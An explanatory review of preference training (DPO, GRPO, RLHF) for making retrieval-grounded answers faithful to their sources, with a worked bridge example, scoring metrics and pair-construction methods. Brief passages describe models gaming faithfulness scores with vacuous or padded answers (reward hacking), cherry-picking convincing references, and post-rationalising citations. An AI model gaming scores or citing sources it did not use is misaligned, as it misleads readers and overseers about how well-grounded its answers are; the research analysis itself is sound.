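# Preference optimisation and faithfulness in question answering from retrieved sources

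## How models answer from retrieved passages and are trained on preferences

In retrieval-grounded question answering, a language model answers from documents instead of from memory alone. A search step fetches relevant passages, and the model uses them to write its answer. Engineers mostly call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and search engines and assistants now use it. It is attractive because readers can check an answer against its sources. That only helps if the answer is faithful, meaning that the passages support every claim in it, and answers often aren't. Preference optimisation is one of the main ways researchers try to fix this. They collect pairs of answers, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to make answers like the better ones more likely.

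### From question to answer

A search engine takes the question and returns passages in order of relevance. Software pastes the top few into a prompt with the question and an instruction. A language model, called the generator, then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

At each step, the generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The retrieved passages are part of the text it conditions on, but nothing restricts the output to what they contain. The weights that process the passages also store the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training without any passage, and both influence the probabilities. A sentence that otherwise follows the source closely can therefore include a plausible but unsupported cause, or a date imperfectly recalled from training.

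How often this happens varies widely with the model and the question. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on five sets of questions and examined only the sentences that the models wrote themselves rather than copied from the passages. Before the four models were trained further, the passages failed to support between about 2% and 40% of these sentences, as judged by another language model. Qwen3.5-9B averaged just under 5%, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B about 25%.

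A model can also answer from its training when the passage in its prompt gives a different answer. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, wrote passages about popular Wikipedia subjects and swapped a key fact in each for a false one. ChatGPT-4o gave the passage's answer to 12% of the simplest questions and the answer from its training to 57%. Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, followed the passage 62% of the time. The models are old and the test is harsh, and because the passages were false, many readers would have preferred the answer from training.

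### One bridge, five answers

In an invented example, a user asks, "When did the Ostrey Bridge open?" and the search step returns two short passages.

> Passage 1: Work on the Ostrey Bridge began in 1928. The bridge opened to road traffic on 14 May 1932, eight months behind schedule.

> Passage 2: The Ostrey Bridge carries the coast road over the river Venn. A ferry served the crossing until the bridge opened.

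Here are five answers that a generator might write.

| Answer | Kind |
|---|---|
| Drivers could use the Ostrey Bridge from May 1932, when it replaced a ferry. | Faithful, in the model's own words |
| The bridge opened to road traffic on 14 May 1932, eight months behind schedule. | Copied |
| The Ostrey Bridge opened in May 1932. A strike at the steelworks had delayed it. | Partly unsupported |
| The Ostrey Bridge opened at some point. | Vacuous |
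| The passages do not contain enough information to answer this question. | Needless refusal |

The strike is a typical unsupported claim, because Passage 1 mentions a delay without giving a cause and the generator supplies one. The strike may have happened, but a reader relying on the passages can't tell. The vacuous answer is supported, but only because it adds nothing to the question. The refusal would be correct if the passages lacked a date, but they include one.

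Sorting answers like this by hand is slow, so researchers often use a support checker, a model that estimates whether passages support a sentence. The checker in Pham and colleagues' training runs returns a probability, and a sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 0.5.

### Imitation, then comparison

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to make each token in a set of good answers more probable given the text before it. In the bridge example, the model would see the question, the two passages and the faithful answer. This teaches format and manner well enough, but the answer that mentions the strike never appears in the data, so nothing in training marks it as a mistake.

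Comparisons bring in the bad answer. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Such labels are also often easier to get than expert demonstrations, since choosing between two answers takes less work than writing a good one. To learn from them, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap:

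P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to about 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

The classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses this formula to fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts r from the pairs. The generator then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to run off the rails, so the aim includes a brake:

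maximise the average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

Here π is the model being trained and ref is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over answers y sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the generator can collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

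Two systems applied this method to question answering with sources. At OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, open pages and save extracts to cite. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser, for SFT, and about 21,500 comparisons between answers, mostly to train a reward model. Their best version used no reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The next year, at DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, which attaches a verbatim quotation to its answer. They trained its reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. Raters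 found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of explanatory ones, though each set held only about 120 questions. Both teams used sources partly because raters can check a claim against a quotation far more easily than they can find out for themselves whether it is true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. Menick and colleagues noted that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", and GopherCite's answers were no more truthful on a test built around common misconceptions.

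### How DPO turns the aim into a loss

The classic recipe keeps four models in memory at once, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same aim with two, the model in training and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO with a short piece of algebra, and the method's later problems stem from that derivation.

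Fix one prompt, that is, one question with its passages. Write π(y) and ref(y) for the probabilities that the two models give to an answer y. For any reward r, the model that best meets the aim is

best(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To get the best model, we multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divide by Z, the sum of all these products, so that the results add up to one. This model is the best because the aim can be rewritten as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ best). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and best are the same.

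This formula is no use directly, since Z runs over every answer that anyone could write. But it also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(best(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the difference r(a) − r(b). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the term that nobody could compute cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of two language models. The last step is to put π in the place of best, and to choose its weights so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. For one pair, with a preferred and b rejected, this means making the following number small:

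loss = −log σ( β log(π(a)/ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/ref(b)) )

The quantity β log(π(y)/ref(y)), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, replaces the separate reward model. It is higher when the model in training gives an answer more probability than the reference model does. The cancellation requires both answers to respond to the same question and the same passages. This matters for retrieval, because the derivation does not cover a pair in which one answer was written from good passages and the other from bad passages, each with its own prompt.

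The table illustrates the loss with made-up numbers for the bridge example. It gives the natural logarithms of the probability of each whole answer partway through training, where a is the faithful answer and b is the one with the strike.

| | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful answer (a) | −20 | −19 | +1 |
| Answer with the strike (b) | −18 | −21 | −3 |

The reference model gave the strike answer the higher probability, by a factor of about seven. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. With the numbers in the table and β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.3, the gap is 0.4, σ(0.4) is 0.60, and the loss has fallen to 0.51. The next update again pushes towards a and away from b, with a strength proportional to σ(−0.4), or 0.40. This weight was 0.50 at the start and shrinks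 as the model gets the pair right. It seems to matter in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the text degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap, so changes of −4 and −8 would give the same loss as +1 and −3.

The constant β sets how far the model must move from the reference model to fit a preference pair. For the loss to put the probability that a wins at 90%, the difference between the two changes has to reach 2.2/β. With β = 0.5 that is 4.4, so the odds of a against b must grow 81-fold relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1 it is 22, and the odds must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion, though this growth is spread over all the tokens of both answers. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

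Their experiments covered film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and no retrieval. Bi and colleagues applied the method to answering from passages, using pairs in which the preferred answer follows an altered passage and the rejected one follows the model's memory. On the simplest questions, DPO raised Llama-2-7B's rate of following the passage from 62% to 92%, while SFT on the faithful answers reached only 63%. The test somewhat favours DPO, because it draws on the same benchmark as the training pairs and measures the contrast they contain, but the result still fairly illustrates what a rejected answer can add.

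### Answers from a file and answers written during training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, returns to reinforcement learning but removes a computationally demanding part. Older methods train an extra network to predict the expected reward, which serves as a baseline for judging each answer. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes all the tokens of an above-average answer more likely and those of a below-average answer less likely. A KL penalty again keeps the model close to its reference. Because GRPO judges each answer only against others in its group, it often uses many more samples per prompt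 than other methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The original experiments used 64, and Pham and colleagues used 8. Suppose the group is the five bridge answers, the reward is the share of sentences that a support checker accepts, and the refusal scores 0. The faithful, copied and vacuous answers score 1, and the one with the strike scores 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.4, which gives advantages of +0.75 for the first three answers, −0.5 for the one with the strike and −1.75 for the refusal. The vacuous answer gets the same advantage as the faithful one, which encourages reward hacking, meaning raising the score without the quality it stands for.

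The other big difference between GRPO and DPO is where the answers come from. Standard DPO works offline, from a fixed set of answer pairs that the starting model or another model wrote earlier. GRPO works online, with the model in training writing new answers at every step. *DeepSeekMath* isolates this factor reasonably well by comparing two fine-tuning runs, one on correct solutions sampled from the starting model and the other on correct solutions sampled from the model as it changed. The two performed similarly early on, but the online run did clearly better later, once the model had diverged from the starting model. Those runs used mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. A support checker is less reliable, and a generator that keeps sampling has many more chances to produce an answer that the checker wrongly accepts.

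If another model wrote the offline pairs, the model in training may start out giving both answers in a pair very little probability, so the comparison concerns text it would hardly ever produce. Rafailov and colleagues suggest partly addressing this by first running SFT on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference model. It is less clear whether DPO handles unfamiliar prompts worse than classic reinforcement learning does. Xiao and colleagues rate DPO as weak on such prompts and reinforcement learning as strong, arguing that DPO overfits its pairs. But in an early test by Rafailov and colleagues, models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles, and the DPO model's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for the reinforcement-learning model.

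In practice the two approaches overlap. A team can sample new answers from a partly trained model, label them and run DPO again, and Xiao and colleagues survey several methods that do this. In the bridge example, once the model stops mentioning the strike, the next round of pairs can include whatever it has started to invent instead.

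## What counts as a faithful answer

Before labelling one bridge answer as more faithful than another, people have to decide when a passage supports a claim. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, for TREC, an annual shared evaluation of search systems. They told their model judge to put "according to the citation" in front of the claim and ask whether the result is accurate. "According to the passages, the Ostrey Bridge opened in May 1932" passes, but "According to the passages, a strike delayed the bridge" fails, however likely a strike may be. An answer is faithful only if every claim in it passes, so including the strike makes the answer unfaithful even if its other claims are supported.

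Some researchers define the word differently. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, call an answer grounded only if it is also correct and its citations support it. Others reserve "faithful" for statements that the model actually took from the source. The narrower definition used here is practical because anyone can apply it with only the answer and the passages, but it leaves out much that readers care about.

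### Correct, complete and well cited

An answer can be correct without being faithful, as the answer that mentions a strike would be if a strike really did delay the bridge. An answer that repeats a factual error from the passage is faithful but incorrect.

Scoring only correctness favours models that go beyond their sources. Suppose a reference answer lists four facts and the retrieved passages contain two of them. A model that keeps to the passages can recover at most half of the facts, while one that fills the gaps from memory can get full marks. Song and colleagues avoid this by counting only the reference facts that the passages contain.

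Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model uses what it retrieves. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined Search-R1, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to run searches while it reasons. Two versions answered 48% and 49% of one set of questions correctly. According to a model judge, the reasoning properly used newly retrieved text 69% of the time in one version and 24% in the other. The judge's figures describe the reasoning and not the final answers, but the gap would be hard to guess from the accuracy. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe models that cite an irrelevant document or confuse two entities and still give the reference answer. Their results also include cases where the reasoning was judged faithful but the answer didn't match the reference. On MuSiQue, a set of questions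 that each need facts from several passages, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact reference answer 36% of the time, while a judge passed 58% of its reasoning as faithful. Some of that difference may come from correct answers that were worded differently, which exact matching rejects.

Completeness is also separate from faithfulness. "The Ostrey Bridge opened at some point" is faithful but too vague to be useful. A faithful answer can mislead by omission. If Passage 1 had added that the bridge closed for repairs a week later, "The bridge opened in May 1932" would still pass the test. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores cited answers automatically, and reported tests of two shortcuts. One used the whole top-ranked passage as the answer, and the other used only its first two sentences. Both cited the passage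 and got almost perfect citation scores. Only other measures showed that the whole passage was unnaturally long and that the two sentences left out too much.

An otherwise faithful answer can also cite the wrong passage. If the generator cites Passage 2 for the statement that the bridge opened on 14 May 1932, but the date is in a different supplied passage, a reader who checks Passage 2 won't find it.

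### Citing a passage without using it

A model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from memory, then find a passage that mentions Berlin and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Citing a passage about Berlin's nightlife would be plainly wrong, but if the passage names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct and nobody can tell from the output whether the passage influenced the answer.

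For Wallat and colleagues, a citation is faithful only if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. Most evaluations check for support but not for causal influence, which is harder to test. One test is to alter the relevant fact in the cited document, after which the model should either change its statement or reach it some other way. The altered passages that Bi and colleagues used in *Context-DPO* work much like this test. Another test, which Wallat and colleagues ran, is to add an irrelevant document. If the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

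The researchers gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from documents, real user questions with five passages each. The model attached its citations to short phrases, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers then added one of these phrases to the end of a different passage, where it had no context, and asked the question again. When the same statement reappeared, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random passage, 57% if the model had rated it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

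This is good evidence that the model places citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. The passage that originally supported the statement was still in the prompt, so the model may have read the answer there and then cited an extra passage. In this set-up Command R+ also writes its answer first without citations and then again with them, which makes it easy to match passages to an answer it has already written. The 57% is a rate for planted phrases in one model, so it doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised, although the paper's abstract gives that impression.

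A reader who checks the Berlin citation is no worse off if the model answered from memory. But a model that habitually answers from memory will contradict the passage when the two disagree. Actual use of the source therefore seems best treated as a predictor of whether the model's next answer will be faithful, rather than as a requirement for this one to be faithful.

### Where the definition gets difficult

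A claim is unfaithful if it neither appears in any of the passages nor follows from them, even if it is true. This rule is hard to apply because someone who knows the topic may not notice that the passage lacks the fact. Thakur and colleagues found that trained assessors occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it at all, and suspected that the assessors had relied on their own knowledge. Song and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications the model should add what it knows. Strict faithfulness is the wrong target for those applications.

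An answer that repeats a false claim from the passage is still faithful. If faithfulness required truth, a checker would need to know the truth about every topic, and people supply passages because they don't want to depend on what a model knows. Whether the model should trust the passage is a separate question.

The bridge answer labelled as faithful, "Drivers could use the Ostrey Bridge from May 1932, when it replaced a ferry," is a small inference. Passage 1 gives the date and Passage 2 the ferry, and neither alone supports the whole sentence. Together they support it in the ordinary sense, because a reader who accepts both can't sensibly deny it. Scoring rules differ, though. The answer passes the test used by Gao and colleagues, who check a sentence against the combined text of all the passages cited for it. It fails the rule in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which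 covers systems that write cited reports and requires each cited document to support the full sentence by itself. The difference between an inference and a guess is also a matter of degree. The planned opening must have been around September 1931, eight months before the real one. "Construction took four years" is roughly right, but a strict checker might reject it, since work could have started at any time in 1928. "The builders ran short of money" is a guess.

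Suppose a third passage says the bridge opened in 1933. One passage now supports the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" and another contradicts it. If the sentence cites Passage 1, it passes a check against the cited passage alone. Pham and colleagues told their judge to treat all the passages as one document and to reject any statement that contradicts it. Read literally, that instruction rules out both dates. The safest answer reports the disagreement, because "One source gives May 1932 and another gives 1933" is faithful whichever date is right.

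A refusal makes no claim about the bridge for the passages to support. Its share of supported claims is therefore zero divided by zero, and whoever designs the score has to pick a value. Full marks would make refusing the safest policy, while a zero would penalise a model for reporting that the search failed. Song and colleagues' Trust-Score grades refusals separately, by whether the passages contained an answer. Taken literally, the bridge refusal does make one false claim, that the passages lack the information.

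### Counting supported sentences

To score an answer against this definition, software splits it into pieces, usually sentences. Sentences are easy to find but can hold several claims. "A strike at the steelworks had delayed it" contains a supported claim, that there was a delay, and an unsupported one, that a strike caused it. Sentence-level scoring fails the whole sentence, while claim-level scoring gives it one out of two. Claims are more precise, but a model has to extract them, and small fragments tend to lose their meaning, as when "it" in the strike sentence is separated from the sentence before.

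The support checker then gives each sentence s a probability, g(s, P), that the passages P support it. Many checkers come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. For an answer with n sentences and a threshold κ,

faithfulness score = (number of sentences with g(s, P) ≥ κ) / n

With κ = 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.51 counts as much as one that scores 0.99, and a sentence that scores 0.49 counts for nothing. A higher threshold lets fewer invented sentences through but also rejects more sentences that paraphrase the source fairly. Scoring an answer by its share of supported sentences is also more lenient than the strict rule, under which a single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. For example, a ten-sentence answer with one invented sentence scores 0.9.

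The table shows hand-assigned scores for the five bridge answers. The "first citation only" column uses Thakur and colleagues' rule, under which a sentence scores 1 if the first passage it cites fully supports it, 0.5 if the passage partially supports it, and 0 if it gives no support. These scores assume that every sentence cites Passage 1, except the refusal, which cites nothing.

| Answer | Share of supported sentences | First citation only | Gives a date |
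|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, with the ferry | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Copied | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Partly unsupported, with the strike | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Vacuous | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Needless refusal | Undefined | 0 | No |

The vacuous answer ties for first in both columns, and by the share of supported sentences it would beat a detailed answer with nine supported sentences and one mistake. Padding an answer can also raise this share. Adding "The Ostrey Bridge is a bridge" to the answer with the strike raises its share from 1/2 to 2/3 without changing what it says about the strike.

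The first-citation rule even ranks the answer with the strike above the faithful one. It excludes Passage 2, so the ferry claim counts as unsupported, while the strike sentence gets half credit for mentioning a delay. Thakur and colleagues adopted the rule to save money, since systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence and people had to read them.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues score citations in two ways. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and are fully supported by their cited passages joined together. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and contribute to that support. A citation doesn't contribute if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it.

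If the sentence about the ferry cites Passages 1 and 2 and a third passage about fishing in the Venn, the three together support it, so recall is 1. Neither Passage 1 nor Passage 2 supports the sentence alone, but removing Passage 1 loses the date and removing Passage 2 loses the ferry, so both citations count. Removing the fishing passage changes nothing, so precision is 2/3. If the sentence cites only Passage 1, recall and precision are both 0, even though that passage supplies the date and the sentence is faithful to the passages as a whole. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision measure overlooks partial support of this kind.

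Thakur and colleagues use a graded version. They add up the marks of 1, 0.5 and 0, then divide the total by the number of citations for precision and by the number of sentences for recall. Because they check one citation per sentence, precision and recall can differ only when some sentences have no citation. One system built on GPT-4o scored 0.70 for precision and 0.45 for recall, which suggests that roughly a third of its sentences had no citation.

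Neither measure reflects whether a citation was worth making. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a reader asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" and none on "three months", the only part the reader asked about.

### How often checkers and people disagree

The entailment model that Gao and colleagues used in 2023 matched human labels 85% of the time for citation recall and 78% for precision. More recent checkers often do somewhat better. Pham and colleagues' judge agreed with annotators on 86% to 91% of sentences, depending on which model had written them, and the checker in the R package *ragR* (2026) agreed with them on 90% to 93% of faithfulness labels. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared five language models with a human annotator on news summaries and similar texts,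 and found disagreement on 10% to 29% of sentences.

These percentages can overstate how well a checker spots bad answers when nearly all the answers are good. If the passages support 95% of sentences, a checker that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa and similar statistics correct for this, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues ran two automatic checks of whether Search-R1's queries followed from its reasoning. The checks agreed 95% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.06. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) has a similar problem with human ratings. Three annotators gave 100 answers an average of 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness, but their measured agreement was near zero, mostly because the scores hardly varied.

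In a harder test at TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors on 45 systems' answers. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label on the three-level scale to only 56% of sentences. Most disagreements involved the middle label, partial support. The assessors found no support for 35% of sentences and GPT-4o for 18%, often because GPT-4o labelled a sentence partially supported when the source only shared its theme. Agreement rose to 72% on other topics, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, though they may have deferred to it.

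A second person re-examined a sample of the disagreements without seeing the earlier labels, and mostly did not find GPT-4o at fault. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. The assessors had missed sentences in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o had confused police with security specialists, and sometimes missed the end of the sentence it was checking. Despite such errors, organisers now use models for some of this work. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, GPT-5 mini filled in 7,961 labels that the human assessors had not supplied.

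People are also lenient when they label a whole text at once. Zhang and colleagues found that all five models rejected at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful in one data set, and in between 2% and 14% of those in three others. An annotator checked 78 of the rejected sentences against the sources and found that 61 were unsupported. A checker can therefore match human labels closely by also accepting texts that contain unsupported sentences.

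Many of these errors cancel out when systems are compared. In TREC 2024, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the systems in much the same order (a rank correlation above 0.79). A judge's estimate of how many of a system's sentences are unsupported is less reliable. On one set of questions, Pham and colleagues' judge marked as unsupported 28% of the sentences that Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself, while annotators who read one such sentence for each of 250 questions marked 33%.

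Such averaging does not apply to a preference pair, because its label depends on two particular answers. Suppose each answer has four sentences, one answer is fully supported, the other contains one invented sentence, and the checker misjudges each sentence independently 10% of the time. The checker scores the better answer higher in 68% of cases, ties the two in 26% and scores the worse one higher in 6%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a checker that accepts one plausible invention will probably accept others like it.

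## How preference pairs for faithfulness are built

Since a support checker can mislabel a pair, many researchers produce the worse answer on purpose. They may change a fact in a passage or hide the passage while the model writes, so they know in advance which answer should count as better. Other teams let people or language models choose between finished answers. These methods differ mainly in where the rejected answer comes from, which also determines how the two answers in a pair differ. In an ideal pair for the bridge question, the answers would match word for word until one mentions a strike. Real pairs usually differ in length and style as well, and a model can learn from any difference that recurs across pairs.

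### Changing a fact in the passage

Bi and colleagues take the facts for their altered passages from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple, such as "Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom". GPT-4 writes a true description of Moore that includes the fact, and software then swaps the United Kingdom for another country throughout the text. Asking GPT-4 for a false description would be riskier, because a model trained on the true fact may leave out the false one or contradict it.

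The result is ConFiQA, a benchmark of 18,000 questions in three equal parts. Questions in the first part ask about a single altered fact. Questions in the other two need a chain of two to four facts, with one fact altered in the second part and all of them altered in the third.

In an example from the third part, the question asks for the head of state of the country where Moore, an English footballer, holds citizenship. In the passages, Moore is American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is president of the United States. The preferred answer follows the passages and names Komšić, while the rejected answer follows the real facts and names Charles III. Both answers come from a template rather than a language model. The template turns each fact in the chain into a sentence and ends with "So the final answer is" and the name, so the two answers differ almost only in their facts. A real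 model might well accept that Moore is American and then name the real American president from memory, but neither answer shows this mistake.

DPO on these pairs changed the models of the time a great deal. The table shows the percentage of single-fact questions on which a model gave the passage's answer without mentioning the real one. The prompt in the third column, which needs no training, frames the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to answer from it.

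| Model | Untrained | Opinion prompt | SFT on preferred answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

On three of the four models, the prompt alone produced at least half of DPO's gain. On the two sets of chained questions, Llama-2-7B reached 52% and 51% with the prompt, compared with 54% and 53% with DPO.

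The scoring rule also favours short answers. A response that gives the passage's answer and then adds the real one, perhaps as a correction, earns nothing. DPO changed the form of the answers, raising the share of Llama-2-7B's responses that exactly matched the passage's answer from 0.5% to 65%. In *REFO*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) later tested Llama-3-8B on ConFiQA with a looser rule that only requires a response to contain the passage's answer. On single-fact questions, the untrained model scored 82%, compared with the 36% Bi and colleagues had measured, and the model trained with Context-DPO scored 90%. Different prompts may explain some of the gap between the two untrained scores. On the fully altered chains, training still raised the score from 34% to 72% under the looser rule. DPO therefore seems to have a large effect on hard conflicts, but on simple ones much of the improvement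 may come from the model no longer mentioning the real answer.

The effect also appeared on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where Qwen2-7B rose from 55% to 93% with passages altered in a similar way. Bi and colleagues also checked whether the models had become less truthful without passages, and found that scores on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions fell by about two points at most. They acknowledge that they have not tested the method much on ordinary retrieval, where most passages are true.

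The SFT results are harder to believe. The SFT models trained on the same preferred answers as the DPO models, yet they stayed within about two points of the untrained models on all three parts of ConFiQA. Bi and colleagues conclude that models trained by imitation fail to generalise the aim of following the passage. But training on examples that all share one template and closing phrase would normally at least change how a model words its answers, and the SFT models' exact-match scores hardly moved either. It seems more likely that the SFT was too short or too gentle than that imitation itself was the limit. The gap of 29 to 50 points between SFT and DPO therefore probably overstates how much the rejected answers contributed.

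### Hiding the passages for some of the words

A model will also invent things if its input doesn't always include the passages. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to train a model that writes clarifying questions instead of answers. When a query is vague, the search system asks what the user meant, and it should offer only options that the retrieved documents cover. In an example about the cartoon *Family Guy*, a model trained only with SFT offers a season 17, which the paper marks as unsupported.

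They fine-tune two copies of Llama-3.1-8B to write clarifying questions. One copy sees the query and the passages, and the other sees only the query. The two copies then write the rejected question together, one token at a time:

- with probability 1 − α, the next token comes from the copy that sees the passages
- with probability α, it comes from the copy that sees only the query

Both copies continue the same text, so the result is usually fluent but departs from the passages. It would be fully grounded with α = 0, while the passages would have no effect with α = 1. Kebir and colleagues use α = 0.7. They adapted the procedure from SCOPE, an earlier method for making generated text more faithful to its source.

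The procedure determines the label, and nobody checks whether a particular rejected question is unsupported. Rejected questions often have other faults. For a query about angular cheilitis, an inflammation at the corners of the mouth, the sample at α = 0.7 is "What works to treat this", which reads like something a user would type. At 0.8 the model gives instructions involving soapy water and an old razor blade. DPO can learn to avoid such text because of its form, without learning anything about the passages.

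This probably explains why the copy without passages needs its own fine-tuning. Kebir and colleagues tried replacing it with the original Llama model, which often fails to write a clarifying question at all and so produces poor rejected text. On queries from the ClariQ data set, the model trained with that text scored 50.8 on AlignScore, a support checker, slightly below the 51.3 from SFT alone. DPO with the fine-tuned copy scored 52.4.

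The gains over SFT were small throughout. The final training loss, which weights DPO and SFT equally, raised AlignScore by 1.1 to 2.6 points over SFT alone on four sets of queries. AlignScore is designed for statements, so Kebir and colleagues first converted each question into one. Word overlap with the reference questions fell slightly. When GPT-4 compared the two models' questions for faithfulness, it rated 30% to 72% of the comparisons as ties. Kebir and colleagues write that the DPO model won more than twice as often as the SFT model in some cases, but their figures show it winning at most 1.4 times as often, and on one of the four sets the difference was not statistically significant.

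### Removing passages and adding noise

Another way to get a flawed answer is to vary what the search step returns. *PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) starts with SFT on about 59,000 answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from good passages, then runs DPO three times, with different pairs for completeness, resistance to irrelevant passages and accurate citation.

To build preference pairs for completeness, the researchers gather up to five passages that together contain every short answer on a reference list. GPT-3.5 writes a complete answer using the passages and the list. To get the rejected answer, the researchers remove some of the passages, have the generator answer from the rest, and keep its answer if it omits something on the list. In training, both answers are paired with the full set of passages. This gives them the shared prompt that DPO requires, although the generator wrote the rejected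 answer from only some of the passages.

For the second round, the prompt mixes the good passages with four that lack the answer, two on the same topic and two from unrelated questions. The preferred answer is the one GPT-3.5 wrote without those four passages. The rejected answer is an incomplete one that the generator wrote from the mixed prompt.

The citation pairs are much shorter, each consisting of only a corrected citation and the faulty one. The prompt includes the answer up to that citation. TRUE, an entailment model, detects faulty citations. If the cited passages don't support the claim, software tries other combinations of passages until TRUE accepts one. The software also drops any passage that adds no support.

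The answers in a citation pair therefore differ in one decision, while those in a completeness pair differ in many ways. In completeness pairs, the preferred answers contain all the listed short answers, and the rejected ones for Natural Questions contain only 9% of them. The answers also differ in style, because GPT-3.5 wrote the preferred ones and Llama-2-7B wrote the rejected ones. An incomplete answer can still be faithful, and citation recall was 71% in the rejected Natural Questions answers.

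The table shows how Llama-2-7B changed with each stage on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that have several valid short answers.

| After | Short answers included (%) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 | 20.5 | 34.5 |
| SFT | 38.0 | 75.7 | 70.2 |
| DPO for completeness | 44.0 | 77.7 | 68.3 |
| DPO for noise | 46.4 | 75.3 | 71.6 |
| DPO for citations | 46.2 | 77.7 | 76.8 |

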